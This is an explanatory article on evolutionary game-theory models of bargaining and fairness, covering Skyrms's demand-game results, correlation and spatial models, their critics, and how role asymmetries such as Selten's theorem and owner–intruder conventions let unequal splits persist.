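# Fixed versus randomly assigned roles in evolutionary bargaining models of fairness

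## What is a bargaining game, and what is a role in it?

Evolutionary bargaining models are mathematical and computer models of how a population comes to divide a resource. Many agents meet in pairs, split the resource, and then adjust by repeating what worked, copying others who did well, or expecting the next partner to behave like the last few. The modeller runs this process forward and looks at which rule of division the population ends up following without anyone in the model designing it. Much of the later work builds on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's models of fairness, the economist H. Peyton Young's models of convention, and a simulation that Young wrote with Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein. In these models, some populations share equally nearly every time, while in others one group takes the larger share for a very long time.

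### The demand game

Most of these models use the demand game, also called the Nash demand game (after John Nash, who introduced it in 1950) or divide-the-cake. Two agents simultaneously name the share of a resource they each want. If the two shares add up to no more than the whole, each agent gets what it named. Otherwise, each gets only a disagreement payoff, which modellers usually set at zero. In Skyrms's version, from *Evolution of the Social Contract*, two people write their final claims to a cake on slips of paper and hand them to a referee, who eats the cake if the claims total more than 100%. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor 2022) lists some of the game's uses in research, including as a model of trade agreements, sharecropping contracts and the division of housework.

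Allowing every possible percentage makes the evolutionary analysis hard, so modellers usually allow only a few demands. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) allows three: Low (30% of the resource), Medium (50%) and High (70%). Each cell below gives the row agent's payoff first.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
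| **Medium** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
| **Low** | 30, 70 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of strategies from which neither agent could gain by changing alone. The table has three in which each agent makes one definite demand: High against Low, Medium against Medium, and Low against High. When High meets Low, the agent getting 70 would fall to 50 or 30 by asking for less. The agent getting 30 would get nothing by asking for more, because even a demand of 50 would bring the total to 120 and the bargain would fail. The equal split is an equilibrium because, when the partner demands 50, a demand of 70 brings nothing and a demand of 30 brings only 30. Two Low demands are not an equilibrium, because they leave 40 unclaimed and either agent could have got 70 by demanding High.

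All three are also strict equilibria, which means that an agent who changes its claim alone does worse. The equilibrium in which both agents claim the entire cake is not strict. Neither agent can do better by changing its claim alone, because the other's claim leaves nothing to gain, but neither would lose by changing.

### Why reasoning does not pick the split

When Nydegger and Owen asked pairs of subjects to divide a dollar, every pair split it evenly. Skyrms remarks that this result gets little discussion because it surprised nobody. The even split is harder to explain in theory. If agents can claim any percentage, every pair of positive claims that adds up to exactly 100% is a strict equilibrium, including two thirds and one third as well as half and half. Each agent's best claim depends on what the other will claim, and self-interest and full information give neither a reason to expect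 the other to claim half.

Skyrms considers two well-known solutions in which the agents choose a division before they know which share each will get. In John Harsanyi's version, a fair coin decides who gets which share. An agent who cares only about the expected amount of cake is then indifferent between 99–1 and 50–50, since both average out at half, so no equilibrium is ruled out. In John Rawls's version, the agents guard against the worst case, which does yield the equal split. Skyrms objects that this requires both agents to be pessimists, although they cannot both get the smaller share.

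Game theorists have also proposed many finer tests for choosing among equilibria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), there are so many that in many games each equilibrium can be justified by at least one of them. Axtell and colleagues did not find such theories compelling and preferred to study how a population reaches an equilibrium, if it reaches one at all. They ask where fairly simple agents end up rather than what ideally rational agents would choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that evolutionary game theory has not so far solved the selection problem either, partly because it has several notions of stability that do not always agree. A result about "the stable split" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which notion its author used.

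### Stability and change in a population

The oldest of these notions is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in biology in 1973. When everyone uses such a strategy, a few newcomers who do something else cannot spread. If u(s, t) is what strategy s earns against strategy t, then s is evolutionarily stable when, for every other strategy t, either u(s, s) > u(t, s), or the two payoffs are equal and u(s, t) > u(t, t). Medium meets the first condition, because against Medium demanders Medium earns 50, Low earns 30 and High earns nothing. Low fails because a lone High demander among Low demanders earns 70, while they earn 30. High fails because High demanders earn nothing against each other, while a lone Low demander among them earns 30.

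This definition assumes a single population in which everyone faces the same payoffs. Theorists need a different definition when the two sides differ. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) adopts a criterion from Ross Cressman, which requires that after any small disturbance at least one of the two populations does better by moving back towards its old behaviour. Every strict equilibrium between two populations meets this criterion, including a pair of habits such as "landlords demand High, tenants demand Low".

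Replicator dynamics describe how a population changes as well as where it settles. A strategy's next share of the population is its present share multiplied by its own payoff and divided by the average payoff. Suppose 20% of agents demand Low, 50% Medium and 30% High. Low always earns 30. Medium earns 50 from the 70% of partners who demand Low or Medium, so it averages 35. High earns 70 from only the 20% who demand Low, so it averages 14. The population average is 27.7. One step later, Medium has grown to about 63%, Low has risen to 22% and High has fallen to 15%. The result depends on the sizes of the demands. In *Dynamics of Inequity*, O'Connor uses the same starting shares with demands of 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and the lowest demand earns the most at first.

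Growth under the rule can represent either reproduction or imitation. The same equations follow if each agent occasionally compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and copies that agent if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

From the starting point just given, the population goes to all-Medium. If it instead starts with 40% Low, 10% Medium and 50% High, Medium earns 25, less than Low's 30 or High's 28, and dies out. The population then settles into a mixture of three Lows to every four Highs, in which both earn 30 on average and many bargains fail. Theorists call a lasting state of this kind fractious. The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of all starting points that lead to it. The first starting point is therefore in the basin of the equal split, and the second is in the basin of the fractious mixture.

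The agents of Axtell and colleagues do not copy anyone. Each remembers what its last *m* opponents demanded, assumes that the next opponent will make each demand with the same frequency, and chooses the demand that pays best on that assumption. An agent whose last ten opponents demanded High six times, Medium twice and Low twice expects 30 from Low, 20 from Medium and 14 from High, and so demands Low. Another agent in the same population may have met milder partners and demand Medium. Either may be wrong about the population as a whole. With a small probability ε the agent ignores its memory and picks one of the three demands at random. (The pick sometimes happens to be the best reply anyway, so an ε of 0.2 produces real errors only about 13% of the time.)

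A long enough run of errors will upset any convention, so no pattern lasts forever, but we can still ask where the population spends most of its time. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved a general theorem for computing this. When mistakes are very rare, a population playing a coordination game typically spends almost all of the very long run at one equilibrium, called stochastically stable, which is roughly the one that takes the most errors to leave. In the game above, an agent who remembers ten demands, all Medium, would do better to switch from Medium to Low only if at least five of them had been High. An agent used to getting 70, who remembers ten Low demands, would do better to ask for 50 if just three of them had been Medium, because a demand of 70 would then succeed seven times in ten and bring 49 on average. A state can have a sizeable basin of attraction and still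 not be stochastically stable.

### Three things called a role

In the demand game, both agents make a demand at the same time. In the ultimatum game, one agent, the proposer, offers a division of a sum, and the other, the receiver, accepts or refuses it. If the receiver accepts, both get the shares in the offer. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) connects the choice between bargaining games to an assumption about who controls the resource. The proposer in the ultimatum game initially controls it, while neither agent in the demand game has any control over it.

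Proposer and receiver are roles in the sense that they are places in a procedure, each with different moves. Biologists use a looser version of this sense. *Asymmetric games*, a chapter of Maynard Smith's 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, describes the roles in a contest as positions such as owner and intruder, or older and younger. Both contestants know who holds which role, and both have the same strategies available.

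Economists often use "role" differently, to mean membership of a separate population. Landlords, for example, bargain with tenants and never with other landlords, and each group develops its own habits. Young's model of bargaining has this structure, as does the model in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021), where buyers meet sellers and each side either insists on a better price or gives way.

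A role can also be just a tag. In the second half of their paper, Axtell and colleagues divide otherwise identical agents by a visible mark, such as brown or blue eyes, that doesn't affect what anyone can do or is entitled to. Agents bargain both within their own group and with the other group, and may treat the two differently. O'Connor writes such a strategy as a pair, so <Medium, Low> means demanding Medium within the group and Low outside it.

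Some models combine these senses. Mandal and colleagues study a simplified ultimatum game in which proposers form one population and receivers another, so a role is both a place in the procedure and a population that an individual belongs to for life. Skyrms's basic model has no roles of any kind.

### Seeing a role and keeping it

An agent may be able to respond to its role without ever leaving it. In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) says an animal "knows" its role only in the sense that its choice may depend on it, as when an animal fights if it owns a territory and retreats if it is the intruder. Grafen calls an asymmetry divisive if respecting it would create individuals who, from some point in their lives, are always on the losing side. Animals can see size and age equally well, but adult size is divisive because a small adult stays small, while age is not,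 at least when the old win, because a young animal that gives way now will be old later.

In a two-population model, players can condition their behaviour on their role, and they also keep the same role for life. A tenant who only ever meets landlords is responding to the landlord role, even if nothing visibly marks landlords, and never becomes a landlord. The two features are easy to confuse because they occur together in these models. Arigapudi and colleagues distinguish two-population from one-population models by the first feature, which one-population models lack. This leaves out an intermediate case, in which players switch roles but can still condition their behaviour on the role they currently hold. Suppose everyone in a single population buys houses half the time and sells them half the time, with one habit for buying and another for selling. Buyers could come to take 70 and sellers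 30 in every sale. Each bargain would be unequal, but everyone would average 50 over a lifetime.

| Model or case | What distinguishes the two sides | Can agents respond to it? | Do individuals change sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms, basic model | Nothing | No | There are no sides; all draw partners from one pool |
| Young's bargaining model, basic version | Separate populations | Yes | No |
| Axtell and colleagues, tag version | A meaningless tag | Yes | No |
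| Mandal and colleagues | Place in the procedure and separate populations | Yes | No |
| Grafen, contests settled by age | Age | Yes | Yes, as they grow older |
| House buyers and sellers, as imagined above | Place in the sale | Yes | Yes |

In the models O'Connor surveys, populations without groups usually reach equal division, but O'Connor concludes that fairness is no longer the expected outcome once modellers add groups. A broader claim, stated in terms of roles, is that populations tend towards equal splits when agents exchange roles and towards unequal splits when each agent keeps one role permanently.

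## Why does the equal split spread when everyone draws partners from one population?

Skyrms gave the best-known answer in "Sex and Justice", a 1994 article that shares its title with the first chapter of *Evolution of the Social Contract*. "Sex" here refers to the sex ratio. Mammals bear males and females in roughly equal numbers, even in species where a few males do nearly all the breeding. Darwin and later the geneticist Ronald Fisher explained this by the advantage of belonging to the rarer sex. Every child has one mother and one father, so when females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female. A tendency to bear sons then brings more grandchildren and spreads until the numbers even out. Skyrms wanted to explain equal sharing in the same way, with the success of each habit depending on how common the other habits are.

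### The Darwinian veil of ignorance

In Skyrms's basic model, members of a large population meet in random pairs and play the demand game. Each individual always makes the same demand and passes it on to its offspring. The cake they divide represents expected offspring, so demands that earn more than the average become more common. An individual's payoff depends only on its own demand and its partner's, and nobody can demand more from one sort of partner than from another. Skyrms calls this condition the Darwinian veil of ignorance, after Rawls's idea that people should choose a division before they know which share will be theirs. Individuals in Skyrms's model don't choose their demands, but as a demand spreads it meets copies of itself more often, so it must do well against them to keep spreading.

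Nearly every demand fails that requirement, just as Low and High did in the three-demand game. If the common demand is above 50% but below 100%, every bargain fails, and a newcomer who asks for no more than the remainder always gets it. If the common demand is below 50%, a newcomer can ask for slightly more and get it.

Only 50% and 100% remain as candidates for a stable demand. When everyone demands the whole cake, everyone gets nothing, and a single newcomer who demands less also gets nothing. But a small group of newcomers demanding 45% would occasionally meet each other and get 45% each, so their demand would spread. A small group can't spread this way in a population that demands half, so demanding half is the only evolutionarily stable strategy among those that always make the same demand.

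Two people can also be in equilibrium at two thirds and one third, but a whole population cannot adopt that split as its rule unless its members can tell who is to get the two thirds. (Two separate groups can tell, and unequal splits can last between them.)

### The modest and the greedy

The argument so far shows that no other single demand can hold a population. It leaves open the possibility that a population settles on a mixture of demands. Skyrms studied this with three demands: modest (1/3 of the cake), fair (1/2) and greedy (2/3). Write *m*, *f* and *g* for the shares of the population making each demand. The average payoffs are then:

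- modest: 1/3, since a modest demand fits with any other;
- greedy: (2/3) × *m*, since only modest partners leave enough;
- fair: (1/2) × (1 − *g*), since only greedy partners make the bargain fail.

In a population that is half modest and half greedy, the modest get 1/3 each time. The greedy get 2/3 half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1/3. A quarter of the meetings are between two modest agents, who leave a third of the cake on the table, and another quarter are between two greedy agents, who lose all of it. On average, a third of the cake is wasted, and everyone would be better off if all demanded half.

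Yet the mixture is stable. If the share of greedy players rises, they meet fewer modest partners, earn less than 1/3 on average and decline again. If their share falls, they earn more and recover. A few fair players can't spread either, because half of their partners are greedy and they average only 1/4.

All three demands earn the same at one point between this mixture and the equal split. Greedy matches modest when (2/3) × *m* = 1/3, so *m* must be 1/2. Fair matches modest when (1/2) × (1 − *g*) = 1/3, so *g* must be 1/3. The remaining 1/6 of the population is fair. No population would stay there for long. If a few greedy players turn fair and *g* drops to 0.32, fair players earn 0.34, more than the others, and the population moves to the equal split. If a few fair players turn greedy instead, raising *g* to 0.34, fair players earn 0.33, fall slightly behind and eventually disappear.

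In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms shows that the equal split spreads if more than 70% of the population starts as fair dealers. Fair dealers then earn at least 0.35, the modest earn 0.33, and the greedy earn at most 0.20. The result holds under the replicator dynamics and any other rule of change that makes the best-paid demand in the population grow.

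In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) estimated how often a population would end up in the equal split when two players divide ten dimes and each can demand from zero to ten. They started the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random population mixtures and followed each to its final state. In every mixed state, everyone averages the lower of the two demands, which determines how much the population wastes.

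| Final state | Runs ending there | Money wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 | None |
| Mixture of 4 and 6 | 27,469 | 20% |
| Mixture of 3 and 7 | 8,801 | 40% |
| Mixture of 2 and 8 | 1,483 | 60% |
| Mixture of 1 and 9 | 38 | 80% |

The often-quoted figure of about 62% therefore applies to the ten-dime game, not the simpler game of modest, fair and greedy. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* (1999), a technical report by Alexander, gives the same figure. Alexander and Skyrms found that between 57% and 63% of starting points led to the equal split when demands were coarser or finer. The mixture closest to the equal split always had the next largest basin. When players divide a hundred pennies, that is the mixture of 49 and 51, which wastes only 2%.

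These percentages measure the share of possible starting populations that leads to each outcome. They would be probabilities for real populations only if every starting mixture were equally likely, and nobody knows where real populations started. Skyrms did not find the result impressive as an explanation of why people share equally. Random errors would eventually move a population out of a mixture of unequal demands, but perhaps only after a very long time. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that 1,334 of those demanding 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same moment to move a population of 10,000 out of a mixture of 4 and 6.

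### When like meets like

Skyrms's solution was to drop the assumption that partners meet entirely at random. Two fair agents share the whole cake, while two greedy agents get nothing, so a tendency to meet one's own kind helps fair agents and hurts greedy ones.

Let *x* be the share of the population using a strategy, and let *e* measure the correlation. An agent meets its own kind with probability *x* + *e*(1 − *x*), and meets any other strategy, with share *y*, with probability (1 − *e*)*y*. Meetings are random when *e* = 0, and agents meet only their own kind when *e* = 1. If 10% of the population is fair and *e* is 0.2, a fair dealer's partner is fair 28% of the time.

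With correlation *e* = 0.2, greedy agents need more modest agents around them to earn 1/3, so the mixture shifts from half and half to 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy. A lone fair dealer entering this mixture gets (1/2) × (0.2 + 0.8 × 5/8) = 0.35. Everyone else gets about 0.33, so fair dealing spreads. Skyrms proves that with this much correlation, every population containing any fair dealers ends in the equal split.

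By the same formulas, a lone fair dealer in the fractious mixture of modest and greedy earns 1/4 + *e*/2, which exceeds 1/3 when *e* exceeds 1/6. Below that value, the mixture remains stable, but fewer starting points lead to it. At *e* = 0.1, fair dealers make up only about 7% of the population at the unstable point where all three demands earn the same, compared with 17% under random meetings, so a much smaller group of them can tip the population into the equal split.

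### Bargaining with neighbours

Geography is one possible source of correlation. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each played the ten-dime game with its eight nearest neighbours rather than seeking out similar partners. After each round, every agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had earned more in total than the agent itself.

From random starting points, the equal split took over the whole grid in more than 99.5% of runs. In every run where it failed, fewer than seventeen of the original 10,000 agents had demanded five. The takeover took about 16 generations on average, while the replicator dynamics took 46 to settle.

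These agents both bargained locally and imitated in a different way, so Alexander and Skyrms varied the two features separately. With fixed neighbours, the equal split prevailed in 9,972 of 10,000 runs when agents copied the best neighbour, and in 9,973 when they copied any strategy more successful than their own with a probability proportional to its success. When each agent received a new random set of eight "neighbours" every generation, the numbers fell to 6,833 and 6,964. Keeping the same neighbours from one generation to the next made the difference, and the way agents imitated hardly mattered.

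The equal split spreads outward from patches of fair dealers. One row behind a patch's border, a fair dealer has eight fair neighbours and earns 40. Suppose some agents outside the patch demand four and the rest demand six. The best-placed agent demanding six on the border has three fair neighbours, from whom it gets nothing, and five neighbours demanding four, so it earns 30. The fair dealers it faces earn 35, so they have no reason to copy it. Its other neighbours do have a reason to copy the fair dealers, and the patch grows.

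A more extreme demand can spread briefly. An agent demanding nine with five neighbours who demand one earns 45, more than anyone nearby, so all its neighbours copy it. But agents demanding nine get nothing from each other, and two steps later the agents demanding five hold more of the grid than they did before. Alexander and Skyrms also started the model without any demands of five, ran it until only demands of four and six were left, and then let agents occasionally try random demands. As soon as a very small cluster of agents demanding five appeared, it grew until it covered the grid.

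The equal split isn't guaranteed even here, because a modeller can arrange players who demand four or six around a few fair dealers so that a successful player who demands six is always next to them. Random starts almost never produce such an arrangement.

### Who would choose to meet their own kind?

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, accepted that correlation favours the equal split but asked why anyone should assume correlation. They first reproduced Skyrms's results closely in their own simulation, which used finite populations. Their objection concerns cases where people have some say in whom they bargain with.

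Skyrms suggested that people who make similar demands tend to meet because relatives stay near each other. That is reasonable if genes influence what people demand, but he offered no evidence that they do. He also wanted the account to cover learning and deliberation. If parents teach their children what to demand, and the children later bargain with people raised alongside them, their demands would be somewhat correlated. D'Arms and colleagues saw no such reason for correlation among people who work out for themselves which demand gets them the most. For instance, someone surrounded by modest people has good reason to be greedy rather than copy them.

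They then asked which types would benefit from sorting. Fair dealers want to find each other and avoid the greedy. The modest have no preference, because they get 1/3 from anybody. The greedy do best by avoiding each other. In Skyrms's model all three types sort to the same degree, which forces the greedy into meetings with each other that they would want to avoid.

When D'Arms and colleagues let only the fair seek their own kind, with a correlation of 0.2, the fractious mixture became stable again. Skyrms's payoff formulas give the same result. The greedy now find modest partners as easily as under random meetings, so the mixture returns to half and half, and a lone fair dealer there earns 0.30 instead of 0.35. When the researchers also let the greedy avoid one another with equal strength, the basin of the fractious mixture grew by about 67%. They then reduced the payoffs of choosy agents,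 because someone who turns down partners may end up with none. This penalty never applies to the modest. With the penalty D'Arms and colleagues chose, whose size they admit was arbitrary, the basin grew by roughly another 13%.

D'Arms and colleagues had questioned whether the correlated model would survive small changes to its equations. Skyrms replied with a proof that any sufficiently small change, including one in who meets whom, leaves the overall pattern the same. The model with random meetings lacks this property. Skyrms also suspected that the mixture would become unstable again if fair players paired with each other often enough, even if greedy players avoided each other, but he did not work this out. He largely conceded the main point, writing that the explanation needs independent arguments for correlation of about this size and that his models are only a beginning.

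Alexander (2000), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, also replied to D'Arms and colleagues, using a spatial model that reaches the equal split from a wider range of conditions than either their model or Skyrms's. Correlation in this model arises from imitation among neighbours, which answers the complaint that Skyrms simply assumed it. The model doesn't address partner choice, because agents on a grid can't choose their neighbours. Equal division is therefore better supported where people bargain with whoever lives nearby than where greedy people can seek out modest ones.

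It is a factual question which of these better describes the societies where people first learned to share. *Explaining the social contract* proposes that modellers investigate it by simulating the population structures of our evolutionary ancestors.

### Genes, learning and justice

Tennant (1999), in *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing*, objected that offspring in Skyrms's model copy their parent's demand exactly, whereas sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents, so the children of a successful type may not behave as their parents do. For example, if a fair dealer needed two different versions of a gene, two fair dealers would have fair children only half the time. Tennant built a simple model of sexual reproduction with two versions of a gene and found stable mixtures of behaviour very different from Skyrms's. Tennant concluded that evolution will generally not reach the populations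 Skyrms describes once such genetics are included.

Skyrms generally answers worries of this kind by saying that the models don't need genes. In *Reply to critics* (1999), he defended the replicator dynamics as a description of cultural change through imitation, and in a Tanner Lecture he denied that the approach implies genetic determinism or innate behaviour. A person who copies a successful neighbour's demand copies all of it, so Tennant's problem does not arise. But if demands spread by imitation, Skyrms can no longer use the clustering of blood relatives to justify his correlation, and has to rely on something like the grid instead.

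Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, also questioned whether a habit of demanding half has much to do with justice. Many people think a larger share should go to whoever needs the resource more or worked harder to produce it, and ideas of justice have varied between societies. People in laboratories might also ask for half for reasons unrelated to ethics. Each may think "the other player is just like me, so whatever I do, he'll do too", and see that half is then the best demand.

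Alexander and Skyrms partly answer this by setting out to explain only the easiest case, a windfall to which neither person has a special claim through need, effort or anything else. Two principles are enough to determine the answer in that case. People in identical positions should get identical shares, and nobody should throw money away when everyone could have more. Skyrms had described the result in the book as "perhaps, a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice". But the explanation is still incomplete, since people could all demand half out of habit without thinking that unequal shares are wrong.

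Our ancestors surely divided resources, but Barrett and colleagues also doubted that they had often played this game, naming their shares simultaneously and losing everything if the claims were too high. D'Arms and colleagues had raised the same problem and suggested a looser reading, in which meat spoils while people argue over it, or a fight does more harm than the prize is worth. Skyrms replied that the demand game captures something general about social exchange, and called it at least as important to a theory of the social contract as the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation. The looser reading is more realistic, but it describes people who know each other and can therefore choose whom to deal with. Barrett and colleagues expected such choice to favour the fractious mixture, for the reason D'Arms and colleagues gave.

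Finally, Barrett and colleagues objected that Skyrms allowed each individual only one fixed demand. They added a strategy called Mix, which demands 1/3 half the time and 2/3 the other half. Two Mix players average 1/3 each. A fair dealer among them averages only 1/4, because half of its bargains fail. A modest or greedy newcomer also averages 1/3 against Mix, but Mix does better against such a newcomer than the newcomer does against its own kind. Mix is therefore evolutionarily stable too, so demanding half is the only stable strategy just when demands are fixed. With enough correlation, fair dealing still wins, since two fair dealers get 1/2 each and two Mix players average 1/3. Barrett and colleagues could not say whether a population without correlation would more often reach fair dealing or Mix.

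### Selection on preferences

In the models above, evolution acts on demands, but in Torsell's 2026 manuscript, *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, it acts on what people want, which comes closer to a sense of fairness. Two types of player divide a resource of 10 by demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Selfish players care only about their own share. Fair-minded players subtract a quarter of the gap between the two shares from the value of their own, whichever share is larger. A fair-minded player who gets 7.5 while the partner gets 2.5 therefore values the outcome at 7.5 − 0.25 × 5 = 6.25.

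Each player spends its life playing fifty rounds with one randomly assigned partner. It starts with random expectations, updates them as it sees what the partner demands, and always makes the demand that looks best given its own preferences. Neither player knows the other's type. The number of offspring a player has depends on the resources it actually collected, so the satisfaction fair-minded players get from equal shares doesn't give them more offspring.

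Fair-minded players still score higher than selfish ones, whichever type their partner is. Over fifty rounds, a selfish player collected on average 228 with a selfish partner and 223 with a fair-minded one, while a fair-minded player collected 236 with a selfish partner and 234 with a fair-minded one. The fair-minded type therefore takes over under any dynamics in which types with higher payoffs grow faster. Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 players with random starting proportions. Fair-minded players took over in 990 of them, and the other 10 all started with very few fair-minded players.

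Fair-minded players do better for two reasons. First, they demand half unless they are fairly sure that another demand will get them more, so two of them find a workable division after about three rounds on average, compared with six for two selfish players, and waste less of the resource. Second, when a fair-minded player meets a selfish one, about 90% of pairs end up dividing equally, but the fair-minded player gets the larger share in about 7% of pairs and the selfish player in only about 2%. The unequal splits mostly favour the fair-minded player because selfish players will settle for a small share when they expect a high demand, while fair-minded players dislike getting less than their partner and hold out for longer.

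Torsell pairs players at random, so this route to equal division does not require fair-minded players to meet each other more often than chance. The result does depend on modelling how players learn. Earlier models mostly derived behaviour from equilibrium theory, and so left out the early rounds, when players lose payoffs and the fair-minded gain part of their advantage. The size of that advantage varies with the demands players can make, and when these are 4, 5 and 6, both types earn almost exactly the same. Torsell also warns against reading the result as a prediction about real societies, because the model contains only two types of preference and one game, and a dislike of inequality that raises earnings in this game could lower them in another.

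## Why can unequal splits last once behaviour depends on role?

In Skyrms's one-population model, the equal split succeeded in large part because it is the only efficient division that two agents can reach by making the same demand. It loses this advantage when agents can see a difference between them.

In *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, O'Connor gives the example of a group in which some agents have stars on their bellies and others don't, and everyone expects the starred agent to demand 60 and the plain one 40. When the two kinds meet, they divide the whole resource, and neither agent would gain if it alone departed from the rule. The star can be meaningless, as long as both agents see it and draw the same conclusion from it. O'Connor calls such a tag a symmetry breaker.

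### The same agents, separated and pooled

An example with two groups of equal size shows how much this can matter. Agents can demand 70 (High), 50 (Medium) or 30 (Low). In group A, 50% of agents start by demanding High, 30% Medium and 20% Low. In group B, 10% start by demanding High, 20% Medium and 70% Low. In one case, agents bargain only with members of the other group, and each group follows its own replicator dynamics. In the other, the same agents form a single population and draw partners from all of it.

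| Population | Demand | Starting share | Average payoff | Share one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, meeting only B | High | 50% | 49 | 55.7% |
| | Medium | 30% | 45 | 30.7% |
| | Low | 20% | 30 | 13.6% |
| Group B, meeting only A | High | 10% | 14 | 5.1% |
| | Medium | 20% | 25 | 18.2% |
| | Low | 70% | 30 | 76.6% |
| A and B pooled | High | 30% | 31.5 | 29.8% |
| | Medium | 25% | 35 | 27.6% |
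| | Low | 45% | 30 | 42.6% |

High demanders in group A get 70 when they meet one of the 70% of group B who demand Low, so they average 0.7 × 70 = 49. In the pooled population, only 45% of partners demand Low, so the same demand averages 0.45 × 70 = 31.5.

Each population keeps moving in the direction of its first step because of two thresholds. An agent earns more by demanding Low than Medium when more than 40% of its possible partners demand High. It earns more by demanding High than Medium when its possible partners include more than five Low demanders for every two Medium demanders.

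When the groups are separate, both conditions hold. Half of group A demands High, so Low is the best demand in group B. Group B has seven Low demanders for every two Medium demanders, so High is the best demand in group A. As High spreads in A, Medium fails more often in B and dies out there. High then does even better in A. After ten steps, about 95% of group A demand High and nearly everyone in group B demands Low.

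Neither condition holds in the pooled population. Only 30% demand High, and there are fewer than two Low demanders for each Medium demander. Medium therefore earns the most. As Medium spreads, the population moves further from both thresholds, and after ten steps about 92% demand Medium.

Separate groups can also end up sharing equally. If A and B had both started with the same proportions of demands as the pooled population, each would have followed the same path to the equal split. But two groups cannot stay for long in the conflict-prone mixture of four High demanders to every three Low, where a single population can get stuck.

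Suppose both groups start in that mixture, and the share of High demanders then rises to 60% in group A alone. A's High demanders still earn 30, because they never meet each other, but B's High demanders now earn only 28. Low therefore spreads in B, which makes High more profitable in A, and the difference grows until A takes 70 in every bargain. In a single population, High demanders would meet each other, so the same rise would reduce their own earnings and reverse itself.

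### Selten's theorem

In 1980, the economist Reinhard Selten proved a general result about contests in which the two opponents always hold different roles and can each base their behaviour on their role. A strategy in such a contest has two parts, such as "demand 70 as the seller and 30 as the buyer". *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (reprinted in 1988) shows that the evolutionarily stable strategies in these contests are exactly the strict equilibria, so no strategy that involves randomising can be stable.

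The proof is short, and Geritz (2011) sets it out in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, a set of lecture notes. Suppose everyone plays *x* in the first role and *y* in the second, and each individual is equally likely to hold either role. Write π₁ and π₂ for the payoffs in the two roles. A newcomer who plays *x′* and *y′* earns, on average,

½ π₁(*x′*, *y*) + ½ π₂(*x*, *y′*).

If *x* and *y* form a strict equilibrium, a player who changes its behaviour in either role earns less in that role. Every newcomer therefore earns less in total than the residents and disappears.

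For the other direction, suppose the equilibrium is not strict, because some other action *y″* does as well as *y* against *x*. A newcomer who plays *x* in the first role and *y″* in the second then does as well against residents as they do against each other. Newcomers also do as well as residents against other newcomers, because both groups play *x* in the first role, so anyone in the second role always faces *x*. The residents therefore can't drive the newcomers out, and the original strategy is not evolutionarily stable.

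For the same reason, the fractious mixture is stable only without roles. It depends on High demanders failing to agree when they meet each other, and with roles, two sellers never bargain with each other.

In the demand game, every pair of positive demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a strict equilibrium, so the theorem allows it as a convention. If agents can claim any whole percentage, there are 99 such conventions, from 1–99 to 99–1, including the equal split. The only efficient division that fails is one that gives everything to one side, because the other side loses nothing by changing its claim. If the disagreement payoff is above zero, both shares must exceed it. Without roles, half was the only fixed demand that was evolutionarily stable.

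This conclusion doesn't depend much on the definition of stability for two populations, which theorists still dispute. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compares three families of definitions, which require residents to do better than newcomers in both roles, in the two roles added together, or in at least one role. Strict equilibria meet all three requirements, and the replicator dynamics bring a population back to them after any small disturbance. Some versions of the weakest requirement also admit mixtures. A population never reliably returns to a mixture under the replicator dynamics, though it can under some other rules of change.

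Selten's result depends more on the assumption that agents recognise their roles. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Evolution and mixed strategies*, studied agents who sometimes misread their roles and whose payoffs vary slightly. When payoffs vary a lot relative to how precisely agents recognise roles, behaviour close to a mixture can persist, because only a large group of newcomers could displace it. When agents recognise roles precisely and payoffs hardly vary, a small group can displace it. Selten's result therefore applies better to bargains between buyers and sellers, who can hardly mistake their roles, than to bargains in which each side has to guess which is stronger.

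### Owners and intruders

The best-known convention of this kind comes from biology. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) asked why animals so often settle disputes without a serious fight. In their simplest model, the hawk–dove game, two animals compete for something worth *V*. Each can escalate, or display and retreat if the other escalates. If both escalate, one wins and the other suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by *D*. If both display, each has an even chance of winning.

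If the animals cannot tell each other apart and *D* is larger than *V*, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability *V*/*D*. With *V* = 60 and *D* = 100, animals escalate 60% of the time and average only 12 per contest, because fights use up most of the value of the prize. (People in the laboratory experiment in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* also settled close to such a mixture when all drew partners from one pool.)

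Now suppose both animals can see which of them was there first. If owners always escalate and intruders always retreat, a convention biologists call Bourgeois, nobody gets hurt. Each animal is the owner in half its contests, and gets 60 in those and nothing in the rest, so it averages 30. An animal that escalates in both roles also gets 60 as an owner, but as an intruder it has to fight and averages −20. Its overall average is 20, so it does worse than animals that follow the convention.

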